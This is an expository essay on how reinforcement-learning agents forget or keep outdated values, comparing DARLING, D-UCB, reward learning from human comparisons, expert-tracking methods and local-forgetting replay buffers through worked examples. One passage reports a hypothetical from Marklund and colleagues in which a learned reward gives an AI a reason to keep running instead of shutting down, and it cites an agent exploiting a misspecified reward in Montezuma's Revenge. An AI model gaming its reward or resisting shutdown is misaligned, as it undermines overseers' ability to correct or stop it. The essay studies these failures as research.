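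Adding a new action to a state is much easier to handle. The average running time of the paper's algorithm for this case depends on the episode length and the desired accuracy, but not on the number of states. New actions can only raise values, so the algorithm can wait until an increase is large enough to matter before passing it back to earlier states. This shortcut does not work when a reward disappears, as when someone empties a chest.

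### Restarting everything: DARLING

Forgetting methods for multi-step problems often discard all their data, which also removes the key's outdated value. In *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020) restart a learner at fixed intervals. They warn that applying bandit methods directly gives regret bounds that grow exponentially with episode length. For example, with four actions at each step, treating each sequence of ten actions as an arm would give about a million arms. Their method's regret grows like T^(2/3) when the variation budget is known, which matches the rate of their lower bound, and like T^(3/4) when it is not.

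DARLING, the alternative to MASTER that Gerogiannis and colleagues proposed in 2026, restarts when a test detects a change. It runs an existing learner designed for fixed conditions and regularly inserts a probing episode, in which it picks every action at random. It uses the data from these episodes only to detect changes.

For each combination of state, action and step in the episode, DARLING keeps a list of the rewards received. It also keeps a transition list for each possible next state, adding a 1 if the agent moved there and a 0 if it did not. A detector such as the GLR test checks each list for a shift in its average. In the key example, one test would detect that the chest is empty, and another would detect a change in where the door leads. With 10 states, four actions and 10 steps, there are 400 reward lists and 4,000 transition lists.

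When any test detects a change, DARLING finishes the episode, resets the whole learner and clears all the lists. If the new learner starts from an optimistic value of 1 for both the key and the door and averages the targets it sees, the key's value is 0.5 after two trips and 0.33 after three. This is much faster than 17 trips, but the agent loses everything it had learned about the rest of the environment, which the next section considers.

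The guarantee is strong where it applies. Over T episodes with N changes, the regret is of order √(SAH³NT) up to logarithmic factors, and Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better. The bound that MASTER claims, whose proof they dispute, is larger by a factor of H. DARLING does not need to know N, but its theorem for problems with a table of states has two conditions:

- A probing episode must have at least some fixed probability of reaching every state at every step.
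- Changes must be far enough apart for the detector to collect enough data before and after each one.

The first condition works poorly for chains of subgoals. If an agent must choose correctly among four actions ten times in a row to reach a chest, random actions succeed about once in a million episodes. An agent that has learned the route reaches the chest every time, but DARLING ignores those visits when it tests for change.

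The second condition is demanding because the theorem calls for very little probing. The rate before the first restart is

α = √(SAH) / (2√T (ln T)²).

In a run of 50,000 episodes on the problem with 10 states, four actions and 10 steps, this gives 20 probing episodes, which produce 200 observations for 400 reward lists. With the threshold used in the experiments, the detector cannot signal a change in a list with fewer than 14 observations, even if the rewards switch from all ones to all zeros. If random actions reach each state with a probability of 0.1, collecting 14 observations for one list takes about 1.5 million episodes. By the same formula, T would have to exceed about 500 million for the theorem to cover a single change.

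Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all of their experiments violate the conditions. They tested ten kinds of problem over 50,000 episodes, five with a table of states and five in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. Some, such as a combination lock, require a long sequence of correct actions. The most difficult setting had 659 changes on average. DARLING earned more reward than every competing method in all the settings with abrupt changes and also performed well under drift.

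It isn't clear how much of this is due to the detector. The paper states that the experiments set the probing rate by the theorem's formula. For a linear problem with ten features, the corresponding formula gives only four probing episodes in the run, too few for any test to signal a change. If the researchers followed the formula literally, DARLING's advantage there must come from the learner it runs, which is designed to do nearly as well as possible in fixed conditions. If they probed more often, the experiments support the method but not the settings in the theorem. Either way, the experiments measure total reward, so they show little about how quickly DARLING corrects the value of an early subgoal.

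### When the agent keeps visiting, and when it stops

There is a good case that forgetting keeps instrumental values current. A TD learner with a constant step size α keeps moving the key's value towards the door's current value, so the key's value goes to zero once the chest is empty and would recover if someone refilled it. The agent doesn't need a list of which things are means and which are ends. The delay is also predictable, at about 1/α trips per step in the chain.

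All of this requires the agent to keep making the trip. In the example with another option worth 0.6, the agent stops after 14 trips, and the key's value stays at 0.58. That is harmless while the other option is available, but if that option later drops to 0.5, the agent will go back to collecting a key that is still worthless. A forgetting rule like D-UCB's makes neglected values more uncertain, which would send the agent back sooner but give it no evidence that the chest is still empty. Only a method that links the key to the chest, such as planning, can correct the key's value without another trip.

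Forgetting also requires a learner that still changes. If a network's weights are frozen, it can revise its estimate of the key's value only through its activity, and only in ways that training prepared it for. An agent that always found the chest full during training had no reason to learn to doubt the key's value.

### When the key becomes a reward

So far, the key has had value only because it led to a reward. The problem is different if the key itself brings a reward. Developers often train a model to predict which outcomes people prefer and use its predictions as the agent's reward. But people's preferences depend on what they expect to happen later.

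*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when a healthier ice cream would suit her better. It would also have no reason to cook differently if she found another way to stay healthy.

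In a common method of learning rewards, people compare short clips of behaviour, and a model is fitted to find rewards that would explain their choices. The method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards within it. But someone who sees an agent pick up a key in one clip and walk past it in another will probably prefer the first because the key opens the chest, and the model then assigns a reward to the key itself. Marklund and colleagues consider people who judge each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. They prove that if the clips show single steps from the same starting state, the learned reward for each state equals its value, apart from a constant, given unlimited data and enough comparisons to connect all the states. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

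An environment with three states shows how much harm a small mistake can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. There it can stay as long as it likes or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M, and then return to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, staying there forever earns 5 per step in learned reward, while always moving on earns only about 1.03. The agent therefore stays and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. By the paper's formulas, a learned reward consisting of about 98% true reward and 2% value is enough to cause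 this failure.

The example depends on the goal being hard to revisit and the intermediate state being easy to stay in. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key it needed to finish the level. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. They also suggest that if people want an AI system to shut down, a learned reward function may reward it for steps towards shutdown, which could give it a reason to keep running and repeat them. That case is hypothetical, and their theorem covers only the three-state example.

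Forgetting does not help with this problem, because the agent's estimates are accurate for the reward it receives. Suppose the learned reward gives 0.5 for picking up the key and 1 for a full chest, then someone empties the chest. With any constant step size, the value of picking up the key falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and stays there. A change detector that monitors the key's reward detects no change, since that reward is the same, and a learner that DARLING restarts will learn the value 0.5 again. If the reward model cannot tell a full chest from an empty one, even the chest's reward stays the same.

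Developers could update the reward model with comparisons collected after the change, but the updated model would make the same mistake about whatever people now consider useful. Marklund and colleagues would prefer methods that separate what people want from how they expect to get it, though they doubt the separation can be perfect.

When developers deliberately reward progress to speed up learning, a better remedy is to give the agent a bonus when it moves to a more promising state and take the bonus back when it leaves. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this does not change which policies are best. In the three-state example, the agent would gain 5 for reaching the intermediate state and lose 5 for moving on, so staying there would earn only the true reward of −1. In the key example, the agent would gain 0.5 for picking up the key and lose that 0.5 by the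 end of the trip. The bonus then acts like a higher starting value for the key, which the agent can unlearn once the chest is empty.

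## What forgetting erases: values that are rare but still correct

When DARLING detects that one chest is empty, it resets the whole learner, including its estimates for other chests that may still be full. Forgetting rules do something similar more slowly, because they discount old observations whether or not these are outdated. Some rules make the learner less certain about the value of an option it has not used for a while, and others make it lose its estimate of that value.

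### Losing the count or losing the value

Suppose one option is worth 0.8 and another 0.6. The better one becomes unavailable for a while, as a restaurant might close for repairs, and comes back unchanged. While an option goes unused, D-UCB keeps its average but shrinks its weighted count. Some other learners multiply the stored value itself by the forgetting factor in every round. With a factor of 0.995 and a weighted count of 100 at the start, the two rules give:

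| Rounds of absence | Average in D-UCB | Weighted count in D-UCB | Value that decays towards zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 61 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 8 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.005 |

When the option returns, the D-UCB learner has the right estimate and a large uncertainty bonus, so it tries the option at once. The other learner prefers the worse option after any absence of 58 rounds or more. If it always picks the option with the highest estimate, it never returns to the better one and loses 0.2 in every later round.

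To get this protection, D-UCB also has to recheck options that really are worse. If SW-UCB leaves an option unused for long enough, the window contains no rewards from it, and the learner loses both its average and its count. But the bonus for an option with no data is infinite, so the learner tries it again. By contrast, a value that has decayed to zero looks the same as the value of an option that the learner has tried many times and found worthless.

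Decay does not have to lead to zero. *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, a study of human choice, updates the value V of every unused option by

V ← V + φ(μ − V),

where φ is the forgetting rate and μ a default value. A low default makes the learner avoid options it has not used lately, and a high one draws it towards them. In the example, φ is 0.005. With a default of 0.5, the good option's value takes 220 rounds to fall below 0.6. With a default of 0.7 it never does, but an option that the learner once found to be worth only 0.2 rises above 0.6 after 322 rounds, so the learner goes back to check it. The default then does the job of an exploration bonus, at the price of a wrong estimate. The Kalman filter also moved neglected estimates towards a default, but in the four-armed task this was correct, because the machines' means really did drift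 towards 50.

### A payoff once in a thousand uses

Forgetting can also erase the value of an option that the learner uses all the time. Suppose option A gives a reward of 2,000 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise nothing, while option B always gives 1. A is worth 2 per use on average, twice as much as B. If the learner estimates A's value by averaging its last 200 rewards, the estimate is 0 when none of them is 2,000, which happens with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Otherwise the estimate is at least 10, five times A's true value.

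A constant step size of 0.01, which is about as noisy as a plain average of 199 rewards, has the same problem. A payoff raises the estimate from 0 to 20, and each later zero lowers it by 1%, so it drops below 1 after 299 zeros. The chance of another payoff before then is only about 26%. If the learner then switches to B for good, it never sees another payoff that would correct the estimate.

To tell A from B reliably, the learner needs far more data. A single reward from A has a standard deviation of about 63, so a plain average needs about 16,000 uses of A before its standard error falls to 0.5, half the difference between the options. A constant step size of about 0.000125 gives an equally noisy estimate, but the learner would then need about 5,500 uses to lower its estimate by half if A stopped giving rewards altogether. No single step size can therefore both preserve A's value and react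 quickly when that value disappears.

An uncertainty bonus does not solve this problem without a loss of reward either. The D-UCB bonus is proportional to the largest possible reward, which is now 2,000. With a forgetting factor of 0.995 and equal use of both options, each bonus is about 650, while a payoff raises A's average by only about 20. The learner therefore splits its choices almost evenly and earns about 1.5 per round instead of 2. A smaller bonus would waste fewer rounds, but the guarantee would no longer hold. The learner could also forget more slowly for A than for B, much as *Learning to Forget* tunes a separate decay for each weight in a network. But it would have to work out the right speed from A's rewards, nearly all of which are zero.

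Many things that an agent keeps for what they lead to are rarely needed. A spare key goes unused almost every day but is very useful when someone loses the main one. An agent that valued the spare by how often it was needed in the past 200 days would usually throw it away.

### Unchosen options in people and animals

Psychologists and neuroscientists often add decay of unchosen values to standard value learning. In *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, rats chose between levers while the correct lever changed periodically. The model multiplies the values of the levers a rat did not press by a constant factor after each trial, because this better describes learning within each block of trials. *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process* reports that decay towards a default value improved the fit to people's choices in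 an earlier study of the two-step task, though few researchers include it in their models.

Leaving decay out of a model could mislead the search for brain signals as well as the analysis of choices. Researchers often estimate an animal's values from its behaviour and then look for brain activity that follows them, as *Validation of Decision-Making Models and Analysis of Decision Variables* (Ito and Doya, 2009) did with rats. If the animal's values for unchosen options decay and the model's do not, the researchers will be looking for the wrong signal. *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI* simulates this kind of mistake by generating choices from a learner with decay and fitting a model without it.

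However, a forgetting model can fit choices well even if values do not fade. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses decay towards zero as a model of perseveration, since an option looks better by comparison as its rival's value falls. An animal that tends to repeat its choices could therefore appear to forget the alternatives. The same confusion between habit and value affected the fitted uncertainty bonus in the four-armed task.

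People may also ignore the values of unchosen options without having forgotten them. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* tested what predicted whether 254 participants would repeat a choice. A higher reward probability for the option they had just chosen made repetition more likely in 118 of them. The other option's reward probability had a significant effect in only 13, and in two of those the effect was the opposite of what comparing the two options would predict. The paper concludes that people compare the current option with a threshold and leave it when it falls short. But strong decay would also make the unchosen option's true reward probability matter little, so this result cannot show whether people ignored its value or forgot it.

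Other experiments suggest that the values of unchosen options do change, but in response to the chosen option's outcome rather than by simple fading. In the task of *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions*, people saw two of four cards at a time and picked one. If the card they had rejected came back on the next trial alongside a third card, they were less likely to pick it when their previous choice had won than when it had lost. *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options* found the same inverse relation in five experiments with 612 participants, and it was stronger in people who better remembered which options had appeared together. Plain decay doesn't depend on how the chosen option turned out, so it cannot explain this pattern. There is therefore better evidence that people revise the values of unchosen options without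 new information about them than that those values decay.

### Why decay might be useful

Kato and Morita (2016), in *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation*, use simulations to argue that decay can help an agent reach its goals faster. A learner has to make six moves to reach a reward of 1, and at each step it chooses between "Go" and "Stay". Without decay, the learner becomes fast and then slows down. Future rewards are not discounted, so staying only postpones the reward. TD learning therefore gradually raises the value of "Stay" to 1 as well, and the learner ends up choosing almost at random. It then needs about 12 choices on average instead of six.

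If every stored value loses 1% per time step, the learner keeps reaching the reward quickly. Each trip restores the values of the "Go" choices it makes, while the values of the "Stay" choices it avoids continue to decay. Kato and Morita also simulated the effect of a dopamine-blocking drug by switching off learning after 250 trials. The learner without decay carried on as before, but the one with decay soon slowed down, as animals do when experimenters block dopamine after training. In this account, stable behaviour depends on continual relearning that balances the decay.

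The benefit of decay in the simulation comes from a false estimate. With no discounting and no penalty for taking longer, "Stay" is worth as much as "Go", and decay helps because it penalises waiting. Without decay, the learner also reached the goal quickly when its choice rule favoured the higher value more strongly. Since the learner makes the same trip hundreds of times, it has no rarely used value worth keeping.

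*Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting* gives a different reason for forgetting. Dopamine neurons seem to signal prediction errors by firing above or below a baseline rate, and they have much less room to fall below it than to rise above it. Negative errors may therefore be harder to signal than positive ones. When a cue stops predicting reward, decay can help erase the old association without relying entirely on negative errors. This is a plausible advantage when associations change often, but decay would also weaken an association that is still correct and has not come up for a while.

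### Remembering regimes that return

Old values are most clearly worth keeping when past conditions return. In prediction with expert advice, a learner combines the forecasts of many experts, which may be people or programs, and then sees how well each one did. It gives each expert a weight and shrinks the weights of those that did badly. An expert that was excellent under earlier conditions may therefore have almost no weight when those conditions return.

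Fixed-Share, the standard method for changing conditions, prevents this by giving every expert a small equal share after each round:

w ← (1 − α)w + α/n,

where w is an expert's weight, n the number of experts and α the fraction shared. Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, describe this kind of update as a weak restart, because it mixes in a little of the learner's initial state. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, instead mix in a little of all the learner's past weights. In the simplest version, the term α/n becomes α times the expert's average past weight.

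Suppose there are 1,000 experts and α is 0.01. Expert A was the best for half of the run and had nearly all the weight then, but B has been the best since. Fixed-Share keeps A's weight at about 0.00001, while the mixture keeps it at about 0.005. If A becomes the best again and its weight doubles relative to B's in every round, A overtakes B after 17 rounds with Fixed-Share and after 8 with the mixture. The mixture's memory of A fades slowly. Even if A had been the best for only 1% of the run, its weight would be about 0.0001, and it would overtake B after 14 rounds.

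The guarantees show the same advantage. Under Fixed-Share, every switch adds to the loss bound the information needed to find one expert among n, which is about 19 bits with 500,000 experts. According to Bousquet and Warmuth, a learner with memory has to identify the small pool of experts that take turns being best only once. Each switch then adds only the information needed to choose within the pool, about 2.3 bits if it has five members. However, the part of the bound for working out when the switches happen doubles.

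That extra regret can outweigh the saving. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, compare the bounds for 500,000 experts, 4,000 rounds and 40 switches. With the logarithmic loss commonly used for probability forecasts, their formulas give a regret bound of about 760 for Fixed-Share. The bound for Bousquet and Warmuth's best version is about 620 if the pool has five experts, but about 880 if it has 20. Robinson and Herbster's own method avoids adding regret twice the first time the learner finds an expert. Under mild conditions on the number of experts, its bound is lower than Fixed-Share's for every pool no larger than the number of switches.

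All these results assume that the learner sees how every expert did in every round. A bandit learner does not, and memory helps it much less. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory*, consider a run of T rounds with K options, S stretches between switches and only m different best options. Simply extending the earlier methods to bandits gives a regret bound of order

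√(TK(S ln T + m ln K)),

compared with √(TKS(ln T + ln K)) without memory. A learner cannot even try every option once unless K is at most T, and in that case memory lowers the bound by at most 29%. The factor K remains in both bounds because the learner still has to try options to find out which is best, and remembering that an option was good does not show that it is good again.

Zheng and colleagues show that, in general, the achievable regret does not improve when only a few options have a non-zero loss in any round. Even with only two such options per round, they prove that some sequence of losses forces regret of order √(TKS) on any algorithm. The sequence makes the learner concentrate on one good option and miss a better one later. But if the number of different best options is also small, their method can do better. When S grows like T^0.7 and K like T^0.3, its regret grows like T^0.9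 up to a logarithmic factor, while the standard bound grows at least as fast as T and so guarantees nothing.

### Storing and retrieving regimes

A learner that can observe its conditions may recognise a returning regime without trying every option again. *RASP-Tuner* (Pan, 2026) applies this idea to systems whose best settings depend on outside conditions, such as a server whose workload changes. It stores descriptions of past conditions with the best settings found for each. When new conditions arrive, it combines the settings from the most similar past conditions into a suggestion, giving closer matches more weight. It then searches around a point 65% of the way from the suggestion to the current settings. If the new conditions are unusually far from everything in memory, it creates a new entry.

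An entry's weight depends only on how similar its conditions are to the current ones, so it does not lose influence with age. Pan tested the method on nine simulated tasks, with five runs of 100 steps each. It had lower regret than both competing methods on seven of the tasks and took 8 to 12 times less computing time per step than one of them. However, the runs were short, there were only two competitors, and the theoretical guarantee covers a simplified version of the method. The method also fails if the observed conditions carry no information about the regime, which Pan tested separately by giving it pure noise.

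A retrieved setting can also be out of date. If the best settings for a heavy workload change during a month of light use, the method will suggest the old ones when the heavy workload returns. The regime learner in the reversal task had the same weakness because it assumed that each regime would come back unchanged.

### Replay buffers that forget locally

Deep reinforcement learning agents often store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The usual buffer drops its oldest steps when full, so its size works like a window. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that plan with a learned world model, a network that predicts the next state and reward.

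Their test has two goals. At first, one goal gives a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2, so the first is usually the better choice. The first goal's reward then drops to 1. In training after this change, the agent always starts near the first goal and cannot leave the area around it. The researchers then test it from starting points throughout the environment. To do well, it has to learn that the first goal is now worth 1 and remember that the second, which it has not visited since the change, is still worth 2.

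The ordinary buffer failed at any fixed size. In a simulated robot-arm task, an agent with a large buffer predicted a reward of about 2.5 for the first goal, the average of an equal mix of old rewards of 4 and new rewards of 1. With a small buffer, the agent learned the correct value of 1 but completely forgot the reward at the second goal. In a small grid world, agents with very large buffers briefly did well while the mix of old and new data happened to be right, then got worse as the remaining old data disappeared.

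The researchers' solution, LoFo, removes old steps only when new ones begin nearby. It first trains a network that places states close together if the agent can move between them in one action. When a new step arrives, the buffer finds the stored steps that began near the same state. If their number has reached a set limit, it removes the oldest one. Data about the second goal therefore stays in the buffer while the agent is elsewhere.

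With LoFo, three different planning agents came close to the best possible performance after the change, while the same agents with ordinary buffers did not. LoFo also needed far less storage, keeping about 30,000 steps in one task, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer. The tests covered only reward changes in environments that were easy to explore. The network that determines which states are close learns from random behaviour early in training and then stays fixed, so the researchers expect it to need updating if the routes between states also change.

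Local forgetting preserves what the agent learned about places it no longer visits, but it can still erase evidence of rare rewards in places it does visit. In the grid world, the buffer held about 25,600 steps for 256 states, or about 100 per state. If one of those states gave a reward of 2,000 once in 1,000 visits, its 100 stored steps would not include that reward about 90% of the time. Local forgetting also keeps old data about unvisited places even if those places have changed. If the second goal's reward had dropped to 0 while the agent was confined near the first, the agent would still have planned to go there.

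### Out of date or just rarely tested

These methods differ in how they treat an old, unchecked value because no one can tell from the data which treatment is right. Suppose an option was worth 0.8 when the learner last used it, 1,000 rounds ago. It may still be worth 0.8, or it may have become worthless one round after that use. The learner has seen the same rewards in either case, so no rule that depends only on those rewards can distinguish the two cases until the learner tries the option again or gets other information about it.

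The learner can use an assumption about how often options change. Suppose an option was good when last tried, 1,000 rounds ago. If each round brings a 1 in 10,000 chance that it becomes worthless, the probability that it is still good is about 90%. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the probability is about 37%. The forgetting factor, the window and the stored regime all imply assumptions of this kind. If the learner knew that the option was rested, meaning that it changes only when used, it could keep the old value.

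Checking whether an old value is still correct often sacrifices little reward. Suppose the learner's current option always gives 0.6, and one try is enough to show whether the old option still gives 0.8. Even if the chance that it does is only 37%, trying it raises the expected total reward when at least six rounds are left. With 1,000 rounds left, the learner should check even if the chance is only 1%.

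One try of the option that pays 2,000 once in 1,000 uses gives the learner almost no information. If nothing had changed, 3,000 uses in a row would still produce no payoff about 5% of the time. If the option really has stopped paying, the learner earns 3,000 less over those uses than it would have from the option that always pays 1.
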